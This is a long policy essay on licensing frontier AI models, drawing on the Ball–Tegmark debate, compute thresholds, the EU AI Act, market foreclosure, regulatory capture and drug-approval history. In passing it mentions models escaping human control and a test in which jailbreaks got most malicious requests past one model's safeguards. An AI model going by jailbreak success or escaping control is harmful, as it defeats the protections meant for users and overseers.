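Ball pointed out that regulators rarely ask for proof that no harm will occur. The FAA asks aircraft manufacturers for positive statements about parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a particular technical standard, rather than proof that an aircraft will never crash. The blade's maker has its own obligations, which can extend to how it manages risk internally. Ball doubted that anyone could write such statements for a system as general as a frontier model.

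Tegmark replied that the government only has to specify the result it wants, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and the company can then choose its own alloys and suppliers. Ball agreed in principle, but said that in practice official guidance pushes companies towards particular designs.

Tegmark's approach avoids writing today's engineering into law. But nobody has a record of failures, like the one for aircraft, from which to calculate the chance that a model will escape human control, so an examiner could set a target without being able to tell whether a model meets it.

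Ball took his example of a mistaken assumption from medicine. The US system for approving drugs relies on average results from trials on large groups, because its designers assumed that a disease was much the same in everyone. Scientists now think that cancer, for instance, varies so much between patients that some may need a treatment made for them alone. Ball said the old method survives partly because many people depend on it, including those who run the trials. He still thought the country needed something like the Food and Drug Administration. His example supports the third step of the argument, but it doesn't show that patients would have been better off if the government had waited.

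### How far an approver's powers would reach

Because a frontier model can do almost anything, the regulator approving it has a reason to consider almost any issue. Ball thought that politics would push a regulator towards a broad remit, and that groups threatened by AI would then use its veto for their own ends. He therefore worried that it would refuse to approve models because they threatened jobs. He mentioned a warning that AI would eliminate five million jobs in ten years, and considered that pace slow compared with the millions of jobs that the economy creates and destroys every year.

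Tegmark's comparison with medicines partly supports this worry. He described independent experts who weigh a drug's benefits against its harms and decide whether it is good for the American people overall. Experts asking the same question about a model that could replace accountants would have to consider employment. Tegmark later said he would be happy to start with a much narrower test.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes the kind of broad remit that Ball expected, though it gives nobody a veto over a model's release. The text published by the US Congress counts a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets" as an "adverse AI incident", alongside a loss of control over a system. The Energy Department would also have to evaluate threats to labour markets in its plan for permanent oversight.

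By contrast, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) limits its definition of catastrophic risk to a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also specifies how a model must contribute to the incident, for example by helping to make a weapon or by escaping control. Legislators can therefore write a narrow remit, though a later Congress could widen it.

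### The Collingridge dilemma

Ball's argument is one half of an older problem. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge of Aston University observed that a new technology is easy to steer at first, when people don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but few people foresaw the traffic. By 1960 the traffic was obvious, but homes and workplaces had spread out along the roads.

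Opponents of licensing emphasise how little is known early on. Supporters respond that regulators will lose control if they wait, because hospitals and banks may by then rely on a model and its developer may be rich enough to resist regulation. If a developer releases a model's weights openly, regulators lose control of it immediately.

The dilemma applies to regulation too, so it can't settle whether to regulate early. A government can easily redesign a licensing agency in its first year, but nobody yet knows how well the agency's tests work. Once companies have spent billions of dollars on passing those tests, they may oppose replacing them with better ones.

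Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this favours keeping a model on its developer's servers until people understand it better. It also favours rules that an agency can revise without a new law.

### Why lawmakers chose 10²⁶ operations

Compute thresholds are a useful test of Ball's argument because lawmakers adopted them early, several years ago. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first to put one into effect. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump later revoked the order.

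KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported in 2024 that the drafters considered the threshold of 10²⁶ operations an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best existing models from a more powerful next generation. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that level, and no publicly available model had reached it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, argued that this was an advantage because developers had already tested existing models and found that they could not cause critical harm.

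The number was also convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it afterwards, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that a test with several qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them and discourage innovation. Outsiders find it harder to calculate the number of operations. Epoch AI identified 33 public models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, but it had to estimate the figure from benchmark scores where developers had disclosed too little.

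Critics objected to the computation thresholds from the start. The computer scientist Sara Hooker found no clear scientific support for using computation to measure risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute conceded to KSL that the thresholds didn't capture exactly what regulators wanted, but called this a poor argument for doing nothing.

### How the threshold aged

Better algorithms weakened the threshold first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long the computation needed for a given level of ability takes to halve, ranging from six to eight months. At those rates, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would have needed between 1.6 × 10²⁴ and 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Both figures are below even the European Union's threshold. Some of the estimates described earlier imply much faster progress.

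A developer can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

Models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation while running, also weaken the threshold. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computation could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But without substantial further research, a developer that ran a model like GPT-4 with 100,000 times as much computation might waste most of it. Including this computation in the threshold would be difficult because, although a regulator can add up the training computation before release, customers decide afterwards how much to use when running the model.

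Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's law, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code all set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, but attached no duties to the computation used to run it. Ansari would keep the thresholds to choose models for closer examination and add controls on models in use. The paper examines twenty such controls. Companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them, but none of the twenty would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

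Capable models were falling below the threshold, but the number of models above it was also growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which is tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10²⁶ in February 2025, and projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By May 2026, Epoch AI had estimates for only three models of that size.

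The EU's lower threshold will cover more models. Clark (2024) predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

A regulator therefore has reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Raising it lets more capable models escape the rules, while lowering it extends the rules to universities and small companies whose models may be harmless.

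### Who may change the number

Much of the harm from a bad first guess depends on who can correct it. The main laws and bills give very different answers.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Biden's order of 2023, now revoked | The Commerce Department |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A state agency, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress, after a proposal from the Energy Secretary |
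| FRONTIER Act, July text | A Commerce Department official, who may only raise it |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the most rigid. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. That normally requires both houses to pass the resolution and the president to sign it.

Congress is unlikely to do this quickly. Saxena reports that the 269-page draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it as one bill. They divided it into 11 bills, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor.

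The July text of the FRONTIER Act is more flexible, but it would only allow the threshold to be raised. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years, and at the current rate frontier training compute would grow 25-fold in that time. Raising the threshold would exempt models that had fallen behind the frontier. But the official would also have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

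California's legislators tried to avoid this problem in an early version of SB 1047. According to *Legal Considerations*, the May 2024 text also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law would therefore still have applied to later models that reached that performance with less computing. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Because computing gets cheaper, the new threshold would have exempted more models over time, and only a new statute could have changed the amount.

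There is a case for leaving such choices to legislators, because a statute has more democratic legitimacy than an agency's rule and gives companies fewer grounds to challenge it in court. American judges have also become less willing to defer to agencies when a statute is unclear. *Legal Considerations* suggests that Congress could write a broad definition and authorise an agency to fill in and update the details. This seems the best arrangement for a compute threshold, provided the agency can either raise or lower it.

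The power to update a rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The European Commission may amend its training compute threshold when algorithms or hardware improve, but in December 2026 it was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The unchanged threshold matters less because the EU can also designate individual models below it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models that could be put to almost any use.

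After ChatGPT's release, the EU "scrambled to modify" the law, according to CSIS. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which included the compute threshold, and adopted the Act in June 2024. The chapter's duties began to apply in August 2025.

The high-risk duties were due to start a year later, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, effective December 2026.

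The Act's history supports Ball in one respect. Legislators had based its categories on AI with narrow purposes, and those categories looked incomplete within two years. They kept the categories and added rules for general-purpose models in a separate chapter. They later had to postpone the high-risk duties, which they had designed before ChatGPT, while the general-purpose duties began on time. This is only weak evidence for waiting, because the high-risk duties needed formal standards for many industries, while developers of general-purpose models could follow a code of practice that took less than a year to write.

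But the EU corrected its biggest omission before the law took effect, when few companies had spent much on compliance. Starting from nothing in 2023 would have been harder. The Act is therefore a reasonable example of successful revision up to its adoption. The postponement is more of a failure, since job applicants and others must wait at least 16 more months for protections legislators had promised them.

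Late standards would do more damage under a licensing law. Companies could keep selling high-risk systems while the EU postponed the duties that apply to them. If the law had already required a licence and examiners had no standard to apply, new systems would have had to stay off the market until legislators intervened.

### Standards and expiry dates that leave room for learning

Rules that specify outcomes are one way to avoid writing today's methods into law. Tegmark argued that they would also encourage companies to invest in safety. He estimated that leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% of their budgets on it, and said that drug companies spend far more on safety and clinical trials because they can't earn anything from a new medicine until it passes.

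The July text of the FRONTIER Act would similarly let licensed private verifiers choose their own methods for judging whether a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Applicants would have to explain how their methods would keep up with the technology, and the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

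This flexibility makes a bad test easier to replace, but verifiers would start out knowing no more than legislators about what makes a model safe.

An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule even if nobody has complained about it. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That is a long time in a field where efficiency may triple every year. An expiry date also would not remove the interests that worried Ball, because companies that had learned to pass the tests could lobby for renewal. A shorter period would suit detailed technical rules better, and Congress could keep the agency in place to preserve its staff and knowledge.

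Even supporters of very strict limits expect to revise them. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how MIRI chose the thresholds in its draft treaty, so that the regulators who would later have to change them can use its reasoning.

### Whether experience will come in time

In Ball's preferred process for developing standards, companies build a technology, people find uses for it, and courts deal with the first injuries. Industries gradually agree on good practice, and governments turn that practice into law. He expected this to take a decade or more for general-purpose AI. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might arrive after superintelligence, Ball said they might.

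His own forecast makes that timetable look slow. He guessed that by about 2030 a model would have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, would be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and would speed up AI research. His position is consistent, because he didn't think such a model would necessarily be dangerous. But his case for waiting then depends on his low estimate of the risk as well as on the difficulty of writing rules.

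Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 mostly underestimated how fast AI would advance. Tegmark had warned of this in the debate, recalling that six years earlier most professors he knew had thought AI that could master language was probably decades away. If progress continues to outrun expectations, people may learn the lessons of one generation of models only when companies are already selling the next. Fast progress also makes early rules go out of date sooner, which supports frequent revision more clearly than it supports licensing.

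Politicians may not keep even to Ball's timetable. In September 2026, Amodei published his call for a slower pace. A day later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reported.

Ball also argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. This is a good objection to a ban on training but a weaker one to a deployment licence, because developers and examiners could study the finished model before the public used it. They would still miss what only wide use reveals, such as how people adapt to a technology. Ball believed that forecasters overstate risks because they assume society won't adapt, and noted that elections and the news media had survived tools that might have seemed ruinous five years earlier.

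The two men disagreed less about testing than about approval. Ball said he would be open, depending on the details, to working out what guarantees AI companies should give about the results of tests on their models. A government could start collecting those results now, before anyone knows enough to decide which models should fail.

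## How a licence requirement can close a market

Even a licence with a sound safety standard can do harm if only the largest companies can afford it. It can keep actual or potential competitors out of the market, which is called market foreclosure. The licence is meant to stop developers whose models are dangerous, but the cost, delay or uncertainty of approval can also deter developers who would have passed the review from applying.

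Companies can also shut competitors out of a market without a regulator's help. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model while competing with customers who build products on it. Anthropic is in this position, because its coding tool Claude Code competes with other firms' tools that run on Anthropic's models. Such a company could give its own product better access. Customers are safer if they can switch to another model, so a licence requirement that leaves fewer models on sale also makes it easier for the company to shut them out.

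### Fixed costs and delay

A review costs small and large developers about the same, because examiners have to run much the same tests. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can improve safety overall and still, for this reason, favour large firms.

Delay is especially expensive in AI because models lose their value quickly. Ball argued in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026) that a laboratory recovers much of a frontier model's enormous cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.

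An example with invented numbers shows how the two costs combine. Suppose a new company (the entrant) would earn $150 million from a model if it could release it immediately. Development costs $100 million and the review costs $20 million. The model's earning power halves every six months, so a review lasting T months leaves 2^(−T/6) of its value, which is 89% after one month and 71% after three. The entrant's profit in millions of dollars is:

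150 × 2^(−T/6) − 100 − 20

The table compares it with a company that earns and spends fifty times as much on its model but pays the same $20 million for the review.

| | No review | One-month review | Three-month review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrant's earnings | $150 million | $134 million | $106 million |
| Entrant's result | $50 million gain | $14 million gain | $14 million loss |
| Large company's earnings | $7.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $5.3 billion |
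| Large company's result | $2.5 billion gain | $1.7 billion gain | $0.3 billion gain |

The entrant breaks even when the review takes just under two months, which is close to the 60-day maximum in Gottheimer's American AI Security Act. If its investors expected a longer review, they wouldn't fund the model. This kind of foreclosure is hard to measure because it leaves no rejected application to count.

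The fee takes 13% of the entrant's expected earnings but less than 0.3% of the large company's. Delay costs both the same percentage of expected earnings, so the large company loses far more in dollars, but it can keep selling its older models while it waits. The entrant may have no other income. If it pays $5 million a month in salaries, a three-month review costs it another $15 million.

The result changes if every rival waits equally long. The entrant's model loses value mainly because competitors release better ones, so if their releases are also three months late, the model is as competitive at release as it would have been without the law. The entrant then earns roughly the full $150 million and gains about $30 million after paying for the review, less the cost of borrowing for three months.

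Making every developer wait equally long is hard, though. Companies with models already on sale when the law takes effect face less new competition while new models await review. An experienced applicant may also get through the review faster, and developers the law doesn't cover don't have to wait at all.

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out around the time of the June restrictions and nearly matched the best American models on several benchmarks. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. The shift began before the restrictions, but it suggests many customers switch readily.

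### Requirements that nobody can predict

Investors must commit their money before they know how the review will go. If the entrant's investors think a one-month and a three-month review equally likely, they can expect only to break even, and few would risk $120 million for that. Even if the review is certain to take one month, a one-in-ten chance of refusal reduces the expected gain from $14 million to almost nothing.

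Approval became very hard to predict in 2026. Ball wrote in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do before it could broadly release a model as capable as Mythos. The government privately negotiated the terms for lifting its controls on Fable, which left the next company without clear guidance, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

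The White House then shared its draft review standards with the frontier laboratories for comment in July, but Lau and colleagues found no public draft at the end of the month. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the big companies had read the framework but that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A new entrant would have to prepare for a review whose rules only its larger rivals had seen.

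Start-ups that make medical AI have had a similar problem. In interviews for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), all but one of the entrepreneurs who discussed the relevant Food and Drug Administration rules found the agency's ad hoc approval process legally or financially burdensome. One called the requirements "obnoxiously hard on startups because they're not known". But the entrepreneurs accepted that such rules were needed to protect users.

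This is a stronger argument against official discretion than against licensing. Ball compares AI companies to the cryptocurrency industry, where he says even most hardcore libertarians came to prefer clear rules after their conflict with the Biden administration. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider informal control by a president less stable than a statute. A licensing law with published criteria could therefore make investment less risky than it was in the summer of 2026.

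### Standards modelled on the leading companies

A regulator needs experts to write its standard. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies it will regulate, and that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go directly into the private sector. Officials may well end up requiring whatever the leading laboratories already do.

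Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, and the standard requires every developer to do the same. The entrant has instead removed dangerous material from its training data. Its model may be just as safe, but the entrant has to build a second safeguard or ask for an exemption, while Heron's developer doesn't have to change anything. A standard that set a maximum success rate for dangerous requests would let the entrant use its own method. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute recommends such performance standards in *Rules for Robots*, partly so that the law doesn't favour particular firms.

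The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, describes a broader problem he calls "epistemic capture" in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022). Regulators believe only part of the truth, or something false, because of whom they listen to, even though nobody threatens or bribes them.

A shortage of private assessors can also delay new entrants. Amuse on X compares it to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would largely spare entrants this problem, since only very large developers would need a verifier for continuous assessment. The risk is greater under the MONITOR Act, which combines required approval with private verifiers. Verifiers might serve their regular clients first and make entrants wait.

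### Developers that publish their weights

Heron's developer can promise to monitor its users and withdraw the model if necessary, but an open-weight developer can't. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that many policy proposals assume a single company controls a product's distribution and can govern how people use it. A licence that required developers to be able to recall their models would ban open-weight frontier models, even without mentioning them.

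Such a ban would remove an important source of price competition. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Open models can also do work that closed ones refuse. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards on a commercial model blocked its requests, so it ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

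Slater argues that a developer's duties should depend on what it knows and controls. He points to a California law that requires operating systems to ask for a user's age. After open-source developers complained, legislators exempted operating systems whose terms let anyone copy, redistribute and modify them, while commercial systems stayed covered. But exempting open-weight frontier models from a safety licence would leave out the models that are hardest to control after release.

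A better rule would require an open-weight model to pass tests before publication and would drop any later duties that its developer can't perform. The tests would have to include versions of the model retrained to remove its safeguards. Some models that would be acceptable on a company's own servers would fail, but this is reasonable because nobody can reverse the release. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

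### Stigler's theory of capture

Critics of licensing often suspect that large companies want these barriers. The standard theory behind this suspicion comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now closely associated with him.

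Stigler argued that an industry with political power would seek control over new competitors instead of cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the profits with existing firms. He noted, for example, that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938. A small group of well-informed producers can organise to win political favours more easily than millions of consumers can, as ProMarket (2021) explains.

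He also tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. He found stricter limits where the average rail haul was shorter, and looser limits where more farmers owned trucks or the roads were better. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving two or more railway stations could carry only half as much as one serving a single station. Laboratories with closed models could similarly support rules that burden open-weight developers more than themselves.

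Stigler's theory also allows for special treatment of small firms, which often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily use, compared with 3.8% for the largest. The exemptions for small developers in current AI bills fit this pattern.

Sunstein considers Stigler's general claim false because companies opposed the regulation in most of his examples. He adds that a company may want a rule requiring its competitors to take a precaution it already takes, and that the rule may still benefit the public. Richard Epstein, another legal scholar in the ProMarket collection, thinks industry loses political fights far more often than Stigler supposed. It tends to lose when an issue attracts wide public attention, and later to recover some of its losses on details that few people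 follow. A frontier AI law would attract wide attention, but the details of its testing standard probably would not.

### What support for licensing proves about motives

A company might support licensing because it fears its own technology or because it wants fewer rivals. Suppose a sincere company would support licensing with a probability of 80% and a purely selfish one with a probability of 60%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would put the chance that the company is sincere at only 57% after hearing its support.

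In September, according to WLRN, President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Under Stigler's theory, they might do so if they expected the burden to fall mainly on their competitors.

Public statements about open weights are just as hard to interpret. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Sacks and others accused Anthropic of lobbying against Chinese competitors after it declined to sign the July letter supporting open weights. Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. OpenAI signed the letter, yet The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that it was still lobbying against open weights.

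The terms a company proposes are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. Anthropic's June framework, as Baker Botts summarises it, would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. An entrant below both thresholds would be exempt, which counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic wants to exclude small rivals.

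Laboratories may also use their influence to make the rules too weak. Hashim thinks Anthropic's October draft, which would let only a judge block a model, reads as if the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The coalition letter that ARI published reflects the same worry about lax rules. Capture can therefore produce a rule that shuts out rivals or one that barely restrains anyone. A company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't settle whether the rule would prevent a disaster.

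### Exempting small developers

A size threshold is the simplest way to protect entrants. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act placed binding duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. Hendrix says these would have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If a licensing law used the same threshold, the entrant would be exempt and could expect its full $50 million gain.

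But revenue is a poor measure of danger. The entrant's model might be as capable as Heron, and a developer that gave its weights away might never earn enough to reach the threshold. Newer companies can come close to the frontier. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An exemption lowers the cost of approval, but approval then covers a smaller share of developers. In the earlier cost-benefit example, lower coverage was enough to make approval no longer worthwhile.

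Legislators could base the exemption on capability instead. Every developer would put its models through a short, cheap test for a few dangerous abilities, and only models that showed them would need a full review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, observes that the restrictions of June 2026 applied only near the frontier, so an American company whose models were no better than China's could do more or less what it wanted. An exemption of this kind leaves followers free to compete on price. But companies trying to overtake the leaders would still face the full review, and they may be the competitors the leaders fear most.

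### Cheaper and faster reviews

A deadline limits the cost of delay, especially if the law treats an application as approved when the regulator misses the deadline. Public testing facilities can remove the fee. If the government paid for the review, the entrant would gain $34 million with a one-month review and $6 million with a three-month review.

Mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's tests, would help companies that sell abroad. Suppose the entrant's $150 million comes from three countries that each charge $20 million for a review. The entrant would lose $10 million even if the reviews took no time, but it would make a profit of $30 million if one review satisfied all three governments. The governments would first have to agree on a minimum standard, or developers would choose the most lenient examiner.

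Public testing helps only if the facility has enough staff. Ball wrote in June that the administration had dismissed a new head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, within days, and that its other staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the time since Mythos appeared. If a free test had a nine-month queue, the entrant's model would be worth only $53 million after the wait, so the entrant would do better to pay for an immediate private test.

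### Whether licences add much to existing barriers

Frontier training may already be so expensive that a licence would exclude few additional developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that if computing clusters and models come to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the expense alone will leave very few developers able to conduct frontier training. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A $20 million review would be a very small expense for a rival able to spend on that scale.

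The number of developers near the frontier suggests that the barriers are lower there. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations produced 79 and American ones 68. It also measures concentration by adding up the squares of producers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Developers scored about 490, about the same as a market split equally among 20 producers.

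But the 164 models are a much broader group than the few most capable ones, and counting releases gives an obscure model as much weight as a popular one. A licence that covered only the most capable models would add little to the existing barriers, but one that also covered less capable models could exclude companies like the entrant. High existing barriers are also a reason to be careful, because losing one competitor matters more when there are five than when there are fifty.

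### Approval as a source of trust

Approval might also enlarge the market by making customers more willing to buy. A hospital may trust a model from Google but want official assurance about a model from a company it has never heard of. In the example, an entrant facing a three-month review would need approval to raise its sales by 13% to break even, and by 60% to do as well as it would with no review. With a one-month review, a 27% increase would be enough to do as well as with no review.

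Buyers don't always put safety first. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese models kept gaining users, largely because they were cheap. Banks and hospitals may value approval more, because they answer to their own regulators.

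A voluntary certificate could provide much of the same trust without banning uncertified models. The entrant could pay for one if it wanted to sell to hospitals, and other developers could sell uncertified models to customers who didn't need the assurance. Prior approval is easier to justify when a model could harm people other than its buyers, for example by helping criminals carry out cyberattacks.

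## What approval regimes have done elsewhere

The argument that licensing closes markets has so far rested on theory and invented numbers. But some industries have needed official permission for decades, and economists have measured what happened when governments tightened or relaxed the rules. The best evidence comes from medicines and medical devices. Nuclear power and data protection are useful contrasts, and China already requires approval for public AI services.

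### Thalidomide

American drug approval began after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that its laboratory had checked only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* recounts that the medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A drug was deemed approved if the agency raised no objection within 60 days, although officials could extend the review to 180 days.

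Thalidomide was a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA. She repeatedly judged the evidence inadequate, which restarted the review period each time. Reports that the drug damaged nerves in adults worried her, and she wanted proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Doctors abroad then connected it with severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

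No FDA test had detected thalidomide's danger to unborn children. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, could still keep the drug off the US market because the company had to prove it was safe, so the case supports putting the burden of proof on the developer.

The debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball included a claim that thalidomide had more than a hundred thousand American victims. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives a worldwide figure of more than 10,000 birth defects, about a tenth of that number. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports 17 American cases and more than 2,500 in Germany.

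Thalidomide harmed Americans even though it was unapproved, because the law barely regulated experimental use. According to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*, the FDA estimated in 1962 that nearly 20,000 American patients had taken the drug, 624 of them while pregnant. The true number of victims may be higher than 17. A survivors' group reports in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* that the company gave more than 2.5 million doses to over 1,200 doctors in a nominal clinical trial. A deployment licence for AI could have a similar gap if it let a developer give an unapproved model to thousands of "testers".

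### The 1962 amendments and the missing drugs

Congress closed that gap in 1962 by giving the FDA control over clinical trials. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked, and it ended the automatic approval of drugs that the agency had not objected to by a deadline. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market under the 1938 law, so that success is evidence for the earlier law, not the stricter one.

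The number of new drugs then fell sharply. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted an annual average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody has marketed before) from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 from 1963 to 1970.

He estimated what would have happened under the old law by modelling how drug companies responded to demand, using 1948–1962 data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than actually appeared, and he blamed the amendments for the whole shortfall. He then subtracted the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs from the lost benefits, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. The article did not examine the amendments' effects on safety.

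Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out a serious weakness in Peltzman's method in their 1978 paper, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. He attributed to regulation everything his model of demand couldn't explain. But researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, and scientific advances were making safety tests more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies, who might have become more cautious even without a new law.

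These other causes should have affected Britain too, so Grabowski and his co-authors used it as a comparison. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs companies discovered and introduced in each country per million dollars of research spending, at 1963 prices.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
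| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States by the late 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain. From this difference, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the amendments had multiplied the cost of a new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They meant the estimate to be cautious, since it treats the whole British decline before 1971 as unrelated to regulation. British productivity also fell by more than half once Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness. But the comparison is weak because it has only two years of British data from before the amendments.

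The stricter 1962 law probably made drugs about twice as expensive to develop, but Peltzman was probably wrong to blame it for the whole decline in new drugs. The law did not mainly keep out useless products, since the expert ratings that Peltzman collected classed fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962.

Delay does the most harm when people need a product urgently. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic analysis, concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A regulator that can speed up approvals in a pandemic can avoid some of the losses Peltzman measured, if it knows which applications matter most.

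### The first company to apply

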